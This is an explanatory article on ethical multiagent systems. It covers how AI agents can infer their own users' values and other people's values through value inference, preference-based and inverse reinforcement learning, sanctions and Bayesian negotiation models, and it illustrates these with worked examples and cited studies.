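# How AI agents can respect the values of their own users and of other agents' users

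## Why does an agent that serves one user need to know what other people value?

An AI agent is software that chooses or acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its user. Most research on making agents behave well has looked at whether they do what their users want. But many of the tasks people give to agents also affect others. An agent that books a meeting room prevents someone else from using it, and an agent that posts a photograph of a dinner shares the image of everyone at the table. Researchers in ethical multiagent systems, a branch of computer science concerned with many agents acting for many parties, study how an agent can respect the values of those other people as well as its user's.

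*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020), which gave the problem this form, describes Charlie, a traveller with a visual impairment. Charlie puts safety above privacy when he travels, so his agent automatically photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with his friends. When Dave, a friend he trusts, travels with him, the agent does not need to give up privacy in this way and should stop sharing.

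The paper uses the case to show that one man's priorities shift with his circumstances. But the pictures also show other people. Suppose that a woman on the same station platform has moved to another city to get away from a former partner, and that her own agent keeps her whereabouts off the internet. A picture that makes Charlie safer would put her at risk, and Charlie's agent could study him for years without finding that out. If the two agents could communicate, hers could tell Charlie's, which could then crop the picture or send a written description instead, with little inconvenience to him. A man further along the platform has no agent to send such a message, so Charlie's agent has to guess what he would want.

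Concern for the woman is one reason to find out what she values, but doing so also serves Charlie's own interests. Murukannaiah and colleagues also discuss an agent that decides how loudly a phone rings. The caller, the person called, the people nearby and the library they may be sitting in all have a stake in that decision. An agent that always puts safety above privacy rings loudly for every call from the family. If its user spends the week in meetings, it will often break other people's expectations, and they will disapprove of the user. The paper adds, without developing the point, that a user's values may themselves depend on what others value. If Charlie would hate to expose a stranger to danger, an agent that ignores what the stranger values will misjudge what Charlie values.

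### Values, goals and norms

Charlie is his agent's user. The woman is an affected person, meaning someone the agent's actions affect but whom it does not serve. Both are stakeholders, people with an interest in what the agent does. Much of the literature also uses the term "principals". In the 2020 paper, these are the stakeholders who can act within the system, and an agent's user is the principal it acts for. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals but the patient generally is not, so someone with a great deal at stake can have no part in the decision.

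A value is a broad aim that motivates choices, such as privacy, safety or recognition. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as desirable goals that hold across particular actions and situations. People rank them by importance, and because almost any action affects more than one value, people act on the trade-offs between them. Schwartz's theory names ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence. Privacy is not on the list, although agent researchers use it most readily in their examples. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a framework for agents that was tested on location sharing, uses four values: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. The choice of list matters because an agent cannot weigh a value that its designers left out.

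Schwartz uses the word "goals" more broadly than *Elessar*, where a goal is something specific that a user is trying to bring about. Frank, a student, has the goal of staying connected with family and friends. His agent can serve it by sharing his location with everyone, with common friends, with his companions or with people he names. The goal doesn't settle which of these the agent should choose, but Frank's values narrow the choice. At a mathematics olympiad he ranks pleasure and recognition above privacy, which favours sharing his location with everyone.

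A preference over outcomes also differs from a value, because it doesn't include the reason someone would rather have one result than another. Charlie would rather have the pictures sent than not, and a tourist in the next carriage who likes the attention might too. They have the same preference, but Dave's arrival gives only Charlie a reason to stop. An agent that knew their past choices but not the values behind them would have trouble telling the two men apart when circumstances changed.

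Those circumstances are the context: the place, the other people present and what everyone is doing. A value preference ranks one value above another in a given context. Ajmeri and colleagues write it as a pair, (v₁ ≻ v₂, c), which reads "value v₁ comes before value v₂ in context c". They assume that within any one context a person's rankings never run in a circle. Charlie's two entries would be:

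- (safety ≻ privacy, travelling without Dave)
- (privacy ≻ safety, travelling with Dave)

The second entry is open to doubt. Murukannaiah and colleagues present the example as a reversal of preferences, but Charlie may rank safety first on both journeys. Perhaps the pictures stop adding to his safety once Dave is there to help. In that case, the change is in the value grounding, the rule for how far a particular action promotes a value. Both readings lead to the same decision about the photographs, but they can lead to different decisions later. For example, the railway might offer to track Charlie's phone so that staff can reach him in an emergency. An agent that had recorded a reversal would decline on grounds of privacy, while one that had recorded a change of grounding would check how much safety the tracking adds.

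People who use the same word for a value can also disagree about how to ground it. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, notes that AI research has usually specified values by labels alone, such as "fairness", although their meaning varies with the person, the time and the context. Income inequality alone has many competing formulas. So knowing that a stranger "values privacy" is of little use to an agent until it also knows whether blurring her face would satisfy her.

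Norms are narrower than values. A norm is one party's expectation about what another must, may or must not do. For example, Frank has committed to telling his mother, Grace, where he is when he is away from home. His uncle Harold, who values privacy, has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. When Frank and Harold meet in Times Square, anything that reveals where Frank is also reveals where Harold is. Frank's agent tells only Grace, which satisfies both norms, but Frank gives up some pleasure and recognition.

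People can break norms, and others then respond with sanctions, which are positive or negative reactions to someone's behaviour. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh (2012) imagines a consortium of ocean laboratories that can make a member replace an instrument or retract a publication. In one scenario, a researcher tells the press about a severe algae bloom without the partners' agreement, and the consortium doesn't punish the researcher because the disclosure protected public health. A system designed to make every violation impossible would have prevented that disclosure.

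Following norms is not enough for an agent, because some actions harm people without violating any norm. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that listens to passengers' conversations in a driverless car and uses them to target advertisements. No norm in the paper's imagined transport system forbids this, but it conflicts with the passengers' privacy, a value the system's stakeholders had set out to promote.

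### The framing of 2020

Murukannaiah and colleagues hold that ethics always involves several parties, because it combines one party's concern for another with some notion of justice. They criticize AI ethics researchers for a "single-party mindset", in which they ask whether one algorithm's output is biased, or what one machine should do in a trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people. In their view, this approach mostly ignores the society around the machine.

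The paper instead focuses on the sociotechnical system, which consists of people and organisations, the agents that act for them, and the data and devices that the agents use. The system exists in the interactions among its members, not as a separate program, and the norms between them shape it. Designers therefore have to specify both the rules of the system and the conduct of each agent. The paper calls for both because an agent can carry out an ethical instruction badly or an unethical one perfectly. Making agents more obedient would fix only the first problem.

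Chopra and Singh had made the point about the surrounding system two years earlier with Jean Valjean, who steals bread in *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. They decline to judge Valjean and blame the society that left him only bad choices. Similarly, Charlie's agent would face an easier decision on the platform if travellers and the railway had agreed on when agents may take pictures.

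The 2020 paper sets out six research questions. The right-hand column below applies each of them to Charlie.

| Topic | What the paper asks | In Charlie's case |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | What model of a system, and of an agent, suits ethical questions? | What the agent stores about Charlie, Dave, the other travellers and their expectations of one another |
| Decision | How can an agent take account of the value preferences of its user and of others? | Whether to send, crop or withhold a picture |
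| Verification | How can designers check that a system's rules meet stakeholders' requirements, given a stated ethical posture (a policy for responding to people's value preferences)? | Whether the station's rules on pictures always favour safety over privacy |
| Simulation | How can stakeholders assess the rules against the kinds of people who would live under them? | What a platform is like when most travellers' agents take pictures |
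| Learning | How can an agent elicit its users' value preferences? | How the agent finds out that Dave's presence matters |
| Negotiation | How can stakeholders create rules that accord with their value preferences? | How travellers and the railway settle when agents may photograph |

A good representation has to cover consent, which is difficult because legal writing mostly examines consent after the event, when a court decides whether a violation occurred. An agent has to judge beforehand whether someone on a public platform has agreed to appear in a picture sent to a stranger's friends. Verification is also hard, because a proof that assumes everyone follows the norms is of little use when people can break them. The paper also warns that designers cannot, in general, treat value preferences as expected utilities, the numerical scores that game theory assigns to uncertain outcomes.

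The paper is five pages long, appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and argues by example, without reporting a system or an experiment. Three of its four authors, with Hui Guo, presented *Elessar* at the same conference. *Elessar* studied the decision question in simulation and gave every person exactly one agent. *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) considered dilemmas that involve several users, and cases where norms conflict or someone misjudges what people value. Osman adds a requirement that the six questions leave in the background, that an agent explain its own and others' behaviour in terms of people's values. Her survey found no established formal model of human values, and work on combining individual value systems (a person's full set of priorities among values) had only begun to grow.

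### One system and one person

Critch and Krueger (2020) made a parallel argument the same year in a work on catastrophic risk, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They classify cases by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it, and observe that most technical safety research had studied one person and one system. They doubt that the world would stay that simple, because once a powerful system works well for one person, others will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival laboratories will want to reproduce it. Their subject is human extinction, but the commercial part of their reasoning applies equally to a scheduling assistant.

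Perhaps agents don't need to consider other people's values, because each can serve its own user while laws and institutions handle the conflicts. Critch and Krueger give an example on each side. In support of this view, governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. Against it, the interaction of competing firms' trading algorithms produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent will hold, but they think it is wise to prepare.

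The objection is partly right about everyday agents, since a society can correct many small mistakes after they happen. It is weaker when the harm happens quickly or is too slight for any law to cover. A complaint does little for the woman on the platform once the picture has been shared. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and the best time slots. Each booking is legitimate, but over time the manager's colleagues lose the ability to organise their own work. The assistant, which has no information about their aims, treats this loss as part of the environment.

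### Three situations that look alike

The colleagues in that example neither instruct the assistant nor have agents that deal with it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built on large language models, lists several ways such a "non-user" becomes involved. The assistant may handle information about the person, sense them in a shared space, or produce outputs and actions that reach them. Charlie's camera senses the man on the platform, and the pictures then give strangers information about him. Critch and Krueger's classification leaves this man out because it covers only people who delegate something.

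The situation is different when one agent has several users, such as two parents who use one assistant to run the family calendar and disagree about weekends. Neither parent is a bystander, because both may give the agent instructions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as a coordinator that has to arbitrate, whereas a single-user agent is a delegate. Software has been slow to reflect this difference. The interfaces the paper evaluates put everyone's messages, labelled by name, into a single slot meant for one user.

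In other cases, several agents serve different users, as Charlie's agent and the woman's do. Each works for its own user, and each can ask, offer and refuse. Agents already deal with other people on a user's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) mentions Pine AI, which negotiates bills by phone, and voice agents in the Qwen app that book restaurants. Such an agent has to protect its user's private information and hold its user's position under pressure. According to the paper, existing agent benchmarks treat the user and the other party as one person, and tests of helpfulness count helping the other party as a success. An agent tuned to such tests might treat the phone company's representative as a second user and give up the discount its own user wanted. Knowing what the representative wants helps the agent but does not oblige it to concede anything.

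People can move between these arrangements. Dave becomes a second user if Charlie lets him direct the agent, and if the man on the platform gets his own agent, it can represent him.

The later questions follow from these differences. Every agent has to learn its own user's values and what it can of other people's. After that, an agent with several users has to combine their values, and an agent that affects outsiders has to decide how far to give way to them. Agents with different users have to agree on rules and settle the conflicts the rules don't cover. Since many agents now run on language models, it also matters how faithfully those models represent people and what happens when someone misstates their values.

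## How can an agent learn what its own user values?

The simplest way to find out what someone values is to ask. Psychologists have long measured people's priorities with surveys, and an agent could have Charlie rank safety, privacy and a few other values when he sets it up. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that his answers would not be enough, because direct questions often get incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't reflect how people behave. Surveys also tend to leave out context. Someone may put freedom above safety in general but do the opposite during a pandemic. A form that Charlie fills in at home probably won't cover how his priorities change when Dave travels with him.

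### What people say and what they do

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested how well answers to imaginary dilemmas predict a real decision. At Ghent University, 192 students rated ten trolley-style dilemmas. A week or two later, each came to a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but only 12 students said afterwards that they had been certain of this. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do.

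In the laboratory, 16% of the students didn't press the button, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the choice. Ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what the people who imagined the choice said they would do, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relationship). Among the students who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Their scores on standard questionnaires about empathy and psychopathy didn't predict their decisions either. An earlier study, *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012), found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real experiment than in an imagined version.

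Part of the mouse result is less certain than these figures suggest. The psychologists Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other don't show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly, and it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point and said the study had too few participants to settle it. They kept to the narrower claim that imaginary dilemmas predict real behaviour poorly. The laboratory group was large enough to give a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imagined version.

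The ratings did predict how the students experienced the real decision. Those who had approved of sacrificing one to save several pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable. Other critics argued that few people ever face such a dilemma, but that everyone judges those who do. Often an agent makes the decision and its user then judges it. Answers to hypothetical questions could therefore help an agent predict its user's reaction even when they don't predict what the user would have done.

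Behaviour isn't a perfect guide to values either. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, attribute the results of the mouse experiment to a response bias. On their account, people decide by the same process in both settings, but the real setting changes how readily they choose one of the options. An agent that learned only from behaviour could mistake this bias for a change in what people value.

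The dilemmas in these studies are also remote from daily life. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a paper on trolley problems, suggests that ways of thinking suited to everyday situations may work badly in strange ones, or that strange situations may trigger unusual ways of thinking. If so, the studies are mainly evidence against asking people to imagine situations they have never been in, and less so against asking everyday questions, such as whether Frank minds his classmates seeing where he is this afternoon.

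### Identifying values and estimating priorities

Liscio and colleagues call the whole task value inference. It starts with identification, which means finding out which values matter in a context. Estimation follows, and works out how a particular person ranks those values. (A further step, which combines the rankings of several people, is a separate problem.)

General lists such as Schwartz's ten values are too broad for most applications, because not every value is relevant in every context. Some researchers have instead worked with small groups of users, for example to find the values relevant to a smart home's energy system. Others have used software to extract values from large amounts of text. Liscio and some of the same colleagues had developed a method that draws context-specific values from people's contributions to a public discussion, but a few experts still decided what went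 on the list. The researchers now want a representative set of stakeholders to take an active part, and they want the list to be revised over time. If the list omits a value, the agent's estimates of what its user values will be distorted. For example, if recognition were missing, an agent that saw Frank announce his whereabouts at the olympiad would have to attribute his choice to pleasure or some other value.

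Liscio and colleagues want agents to estimate people's values from their stated reasons as well as their choices, since a choice rarely reveals the value behind it. For example, Charlie's behaviour when Dave arrives doesn't show whether his ranking or his grounding has changed. If he says "Dave can tell me what's around", the agent has good evidence that his grounding changed. One study they cite estimated people's value systems from their survey choices and the motivations they gave for them, and gave priority to the values in the motivations.

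The paper also proposes that people reflect on what the agent has inferred. Many people have never thought about how they rank their values, can rank them only in a concrete situation, and change their minds over time. In the paper's example, Amber takes part in an online discussion of COVID-19 rules, and her agent notices that its estimate of her value system differs markedly from the group's. The list of values may have missed something she cares about, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or Amber may not accept that she differs from the others. To find out, the agent asks her why she upvoted a particular proposal, which is easier to answer than a general question about freedom and safety.

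The paper is a proposal and includes no experiment showing that such conversations improve the estimates. The moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that quick, automatic intuitions drive most moral judgements, with little conscious weighing of values. If he is right, some of the reasons Amber gives will be explanations she came up with after making the judgement. An agent should probably treat her reasons as evidence to check against her later choices.

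### Scoring and weighing values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) turns estimation into two learning problems. A program first learns the value grounding, which scores every option on each value. It then learns a person's weights, which determine how much each score counts. The method needs a list of values from an earlier identification step. It also assumes that everyone in the setting grounds the values roughly the same way, so that people differ only in their weights.

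The paper illustrates this with a driver choosing between two routes. The scores are negative because they measure the time and fuel used. This driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, so the weights are 2 and 1.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

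The driver takes the motorway because the saving in fuel makes up for the lost time, even though efficiency has the larger weight. An agent that had stored only the ranking "efficiency before sustainability" would have chosen the city centre. However, a weight of 2 can be interpreted only once the grounding is fixed, because the weights depend on the units. If the program measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double, the totals would become −9.2 and −9.6, and the same weights would favour the city centre.

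Most tasks involve a series of choices, so the method represents them as a multi-objective Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations (states), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a number called a reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the present state and action. In the multi-objective version, each action has several rewards, here one for each value. For the driver, each stretch of road is a state and each turn is an action, with one reward for the time it takes and another for the fuel. A complete sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its score on a value is the sum of its rewards for that value.

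In this model the rewards can vary from state to state, but a person's weights stay the same. If the states record whether Dave is present, the program can learn that pictures add less safety when he is there. But it can't represent Charlie starting to care more about privacy, so it would treat any such change as a matter of grounding.

### Learning the grounding

The usual way to learn rewards from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which finds the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't use this approach for the grounding, because it reveals little about options that people reject. If someone always picks *a* from *a*, *b* and *c*, any reward that ranks *a* highest fits the observations, and the agent learns nothing about whether *b* is better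 than *c*.

They use preference-based reinforcement learning instead, which learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. For each value in turn, experts state how much better one trajectory is than the other with respect to that value alone. A number *y* between 0 and 1 expresses their answer:

*y* = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

Here A(τ) and A(τ′) are the two trajectories' scores on the value. If they are equal, *y* is 0.5. The driver's city route scores 0.3 higher than the motorway on efficiency, so *y* is about 0.57. It scores 0.8 lower on sustainability, so *y* there is about 0.31. A neural network then estimates a reward for every action, adds up the rewards along each trajectory, and uses the same formula to predict *y*. The program adjusts the network until its predictions match the experts' answers as closely as possible.

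A judgement that one route is better would be easier to collect, but it wouldn't show how much better. Suppose the program learned correctly that the motorway is more sustainable but scored its sustainability −1.9 instead of −1.2. It would still rank the routes correctly on each value, but the motorway's weighted total would drop to −6.1, and an agent using the driver's true weights would send him through the city.

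Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact comparisons avoid this error if the network fits them perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. The learned scores on a value then differ from the true ones only by the same constant for every trajectory, which cancels out in any comparison. This guarantee covers only the trajectories in the data, but if rewards are a weighted sum of *p* measurable features, as few as *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories can extend it to all the others.

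Real experts are unlikely to give answers as exact as 0.57. The paper suggests having them rate each trajectory on a scale and letting the program convert the ratings, so that comparing a trajectory rated 4 with one rated 3 would give a *y* of 0.73. This assumes that each point on the scale represents the same difference in value.

### Learning the weights

Once it has the grounding, the program uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a person's weights. The missing information about rejected options matters less here, because the grounding already gives them scores and only a few weights remain unknown. The program works as follows:

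1. It starts with arbitrary weights and uses them to combine the rewards for the separate values into one.
2. It works out how someone pursuing that combined reward would behave. The model allows for imperfect choices by giving better actions a higher probability without ruling out worse ones.
3. It calculates how often such a person would take each action in each state, and compares this with how often the real person does.
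4. It changes the weights to reduce the difference, then repeats the process.

The result is a short list of weights that the user can read and dispute, which a large neural network trained to copy the user's behaviour would not provide.

### What the tests found

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among actions such as evacuating people and preparing equipment, across 1,200 possible states. The values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great personal risk. In Roadworld, drivers on a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 road segments weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

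To learn the grounding, the program received 10,000 comparisons for each value in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The researchers then checked whether the learned scores ranked 1,000 new pairs of trajectories in the same order as the true scores, under a range of weights. The two orders matched for at least 98.7% of pairs in Firefighters and for all pairs in Roadworld. This difference is unsurprising, because Roadworld's rewards come directly from the fuel, comfort and time figures that the network receives as inputs, while Firefighters' rewards follow more complicated rules.

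The program next had to recover the weights of six simulated firefighters and ten simulated drivers. Using the learned grounding, it came within 0.002 of every firefighter's true weights and correctly predicted more than 99% of their preferences between new pairs. It predicted the drivers' preferences correctly for 95.0% to 99.8% of pairs, but some of the weights it recovered for them were far from the true ones.

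These results are for simulated people who fit the method's assumptions exactly. The paper compares the program's output with the known answers but not with other methods, so it doesn't show that this approach is better. The program also calculated the frequencies of behaviour from the rules that controlled the simulated people, whereas a real agent would have to estimate them from a limited number of observed trips. And few experts would agree to make 7,000 comparisons for each of three values. The group has used real data to test a similar method that needs only simple preferences, though for single decisions and not for sequences. In the 2026 paper, the group says its main aim is a suitable real-world test.

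### Why the same behaviour fits different values

The drivers' weights went wrong even though the program reproduced their choice of routes perfectly, apart from ties. Three of the ten cases show the pattern, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
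| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability at all, yet the program gave it about 15% of the weight. In this network, the roads that save time tend to save fuel too, so a driver who wants to arrive early behaves much like one who wants to use less fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell such drivers apart when different weights explain the same observations. The mistake does no harm as long as the roads stay the same. But if the driver moves to a city where the fastest roads use the most fuel, his agent may take him on slower routes to save fuel, which he doesn't care about.

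Inverse reinforcement learning has an identification problem because many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. The problem gets worse when people choose imperfectly. Liscio and colleagues note a criticism of the technique, that it is infeasible to estimate someone's rationality and value preferences at the same time.

The two routes from before show why. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 60% of mornings and the city route on the rest. In a common model, the odds of choosing a route depend on its weighted total multiplied by β, a number that measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the choice is random, and when β is high, the person almost always picks the better route. If the two weights must add up to 1, each row below produces the same 60%.

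| Efficiency weight | Sustainability weight | β | Predicted share choosing the faster of two routes that use equal fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 6.1 | 77% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 56% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −1.4 | 40% |

The driver might care mostly about time and choose quite carefully, or he might care only about fuel and choose carelessly. In the bottom row, he cares only about time but tends to pick the slower route, perhaps because he misjudges the traffic. Observing his choices between the same two routes on more mornings would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but it wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

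The agent could learn more from trips where the two routes use the same fuel and one is quicker by 0.3, the same gap as before. The last column gives each driver's predicted behaviour on such trips. The predictions now differ, so a few weeks of these trips could separate the first driver from the others. Similarly, trips on which fast roads burn more fuel would correct the errors in Roadworld. The agent can also narrow the choice by assuming that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, which makes β positive and rules out the bottom row.

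The extra trips help only if β stays the same from one trip to the next, and a driver who is late for work may choose less carefully than usual. In Firefighters, this isn't a problem because the program interprets the simulated people's behaviour with the same model of imperfect choice that generated it. With real people, the agent has to guess how consistently they choose, and a wrong guess will distort the weights it infers.

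Learning a user's priorities is harder if they can depend on context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues plan to let weights vary, so that a driver could favour efficiency on open roads and sustainability in crowded districts. This would suit people better than one fixed set of weights, but the agent would have to estimate new weights for each context, and it will have seen the user in some contexts only once or twice. The researchers suggest active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. An agent could use this to ask about cases where its remaining explanations of the user's choices make different predictions. For instance, the driver's agent could wait until two routes with equal fuel use came up, then ask him which he preferred and why. He would be answering about a trip he was about to make, so he wouldn't have to guess what he would do in an imaginary dilemma.

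## What can an agent learn from other agents' users?

An agent can ask its own user about his priorities, but it usually can't question anyone else. It can still learn from other people's behaviour in two ways. First, it can learn what another person values, which it has to know to respect that person's values or bargain with their agent. This takes evidence about that particular person. Second, it can learn more about its own user, because people in the same society often mean similar things by a word like "comfort", and many of them have similar priorities. An agent that has seen its user take three train trips can fill some of the gaps with what hundreds of other travellers chose. This takes evidence about many people, but the agent doesn't have to know who they are.

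### Behaviour and sanctions

An agent can in principle study other people with the same methods it uses on its user, including inverse reinforcement learning, but in practice it has much less data about them. Suppose Frank, the student from the mathematics olympiad, has a teammate called Ines. Frank's agent encounters Ines only when she is with Frank, so it could easily mistake her priorities at competitions for her priorities in general. It also doesn't know what alternatives she had. If she never posts pictures of herself, she may value privacy, or she may just not have an account.

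Sanctions are more informative because they respond to something the agent did. Murukannaiah and colleagues propose, without testing the idea, that an agent learn its user's value preferences from what the user does, whether the user approves of the agent's actions, and whether other people sanction those actions. However, a sanction is most directly evidence about the person who gives it. If Frank's agent posts a team photograph and Ines objects, the agent learns something about Ines. It learns about Frank from what he does next. If he apologises and takes the picture down, he probably cares about what she wants.

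An agent can't tell from a complaint alone which value is behind it. A librarian who tells a visitor to silence his phone is enforcing the library's norm, and may not mind the noise herself. Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose Frank's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Ines minds being in the photograph. It estimates that people who mind complain 20% of the time, and people who don't mind complain 2% of the time. A complaint would then raise the probability that she minds to 91%, but silence would lower it only to 45%. Ten silences in a row would lower it to about 12%, provided that she saw all ten pictures. The woman on Charlie's railway platform can't object to a picture she doesn't know about, so his agent can't learn anything from her silence.

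### Inferring priorities from offers

If Ines has her own agent, its offers provide evidence of her preferences before anyone has been harmed. Research on this began with cooperative agents. Bui, Kieronska and Venkatesh (1996), in *Learning Other Agents' Preferences in Multiagent Negotiation*, observed that even cooperative agents coordinate badly when they don't know each other's preferences. Asking can use a lot of resources and expose private information, so they gave each agent a learning module that modeled the others' preferences from past interactions. This reduced the communication needed on average. The same researchers used a Bayesian classifier for this task in *Learning other agents' preferences in multi-agent negotiation using the bayesian classifier* (1999). Zeng and Sycara (1996), in *How Does an Agent Learn to Negotiate?*, also treated learning during a negotiation as Bayesian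 updating, and proved that it is beneficial under certain conditions.

A Bayesian agent starts with several hypotheses about its partner and gives each a probability. After every offer, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that offer under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose Frank and Ines appear in the same photograph and their agents are negotiating who may see it. Frank's agent considers two hypotheses about Ines, "privacy first" and "recognition first", and gives each a probability of 0.5. It estimates a probability of 0.8 that her agent would offer to share the photograph only with friends if she puts privacy first, and 0.3 if she puts recognition first. Her agent then makes this offer twice.

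| | Privacy first | Recognition first |
|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one offer | 0.50 × 0.8 / (0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.3) = 0.73 | 0.27 |
| After two offers | 0.73 × 0.8 / (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3) = 0.88 | 0.12 |

The last row assumes that the two offers are independent given the hypothesis. If Ines's agent repeats its last offer whenever it gets no answer, the second offer adds no information, and the probability should stay at 0.73.

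### Where the likelihoods come from

The figures 0.8 and 0.3 were just assumed. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, derive such likelihoods from an assumption about how people bargain. They start by supposing that a partner's utility for an offer *b* is a weighted sum over the *n* issues under negotiation:

*u*(*b*) = *w*₁*e*₁(*x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

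Here *x*ᵢ is what the offer proposes on issue *i*, *e*ᵢ scores that proposal from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of the issue. Each hypothesis consists of a ranking of the issues and a shape for every *e*ᵢ, which can rise steadily with *x*ᵢ, fall steadily, or peak in between. With *n* issues, the issue with rank *r*, counting up from 1 for the least important, gets the weight 2*r*/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With two issues, the weights are always 2/3 and 1/3.

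The agent can't observe how much its partner likes an offer, so it has to estimate this. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the partner opens with its favourite deal and then concedes gradually, so that the offer in round *t* is worth about 1 − 0.05*t* to the partner. The likelihood of an offer under a hypothesis follows a bell curve that peaks when the utility the hypothesis assigns to the offer matches this estimate. The width of the curve, σ, represents how unsure the agent is about the partner's tactics.

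Suppose that the two agents also have to settle whether Ines's name appears under the photograph. Her agent first offers "friends only, no name" and then "friends only, with her name". The concession assumption implies that the second offer is worth about 0.95 to her. The offer is worth 0.67 if the audience matters more to her, because she has given up only the issue with the smaller weight, and 0.33 if the name matters more. Because 0.67 is much closer to 0.95, the probability that the audience matters more rises from 0.5 to 0.84 with a σ of 0.3, but only to 0.65 with a σ of 0.5.

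Frank's agent can learn from this which issue matters to Ines, but not which value is behind it. She may want a small audience because she values privacy, or she may just dislike the picture. To infer her values, the agent also needs a grounding that relates audiences and names to privacy and recognition.

With ten possible shapes for each issue, the number of hypotheses grows from 12 million for five issues to about 36 quadrillion for ten. For large negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore update each weight and each shape separately, using the current averages for all the others.

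### How well the models work

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their Bayesian method only on software agents. In one test, a dealer and a buyer negotiated over four issues on which their preferences were directly opposed. The buyer always used a strategy called Trade-off, which relies on public knowledge about the subject of the negotiation and treats all issues as equally important to the other side. The dealer used the Bayesian method, Trade-off, or an older strategy called ABMP, which uses only the dealer's own preferences.

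| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trade-off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Both sides did much better when the dealer took the buyer's preferences into account at all. When the dealer learned the buyer's priorities instead of treating them as equal, its score rose by another 0.05 and the buyer's fell by 0.01. In a ten-issue negotiation with about seven million possible deals, the simplified Bayesian method performed much like Trade-off but reached a better agreement.

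These results measure the quality of the deals, not whether the model matched the partner's true priorities. Hindriks and Tykhonov left that comparison for future work. An agent can get a good deal with a poor model, for example if it identifies the partner's most important issue but ranks the rest in the wrong order. That may be enough for an agent that only wants a good deal, but one that wants to respect someone's values has more reason to care whether the model is accurate. A survey by Baarslag, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, gives guidelines on which measure of success suits which kind of model.

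Any one negotiation also provides little evidence. Hindriks and Tykhonov put the usual length at 5 to 30 moves, and the opening offer reveals nothing about the weights because the partner hasn't yet given anything up. A slow method also takes time that could have gone into exchanging more offers. *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2012) compares several leading models to find out when such learning is worthwhile in real time.

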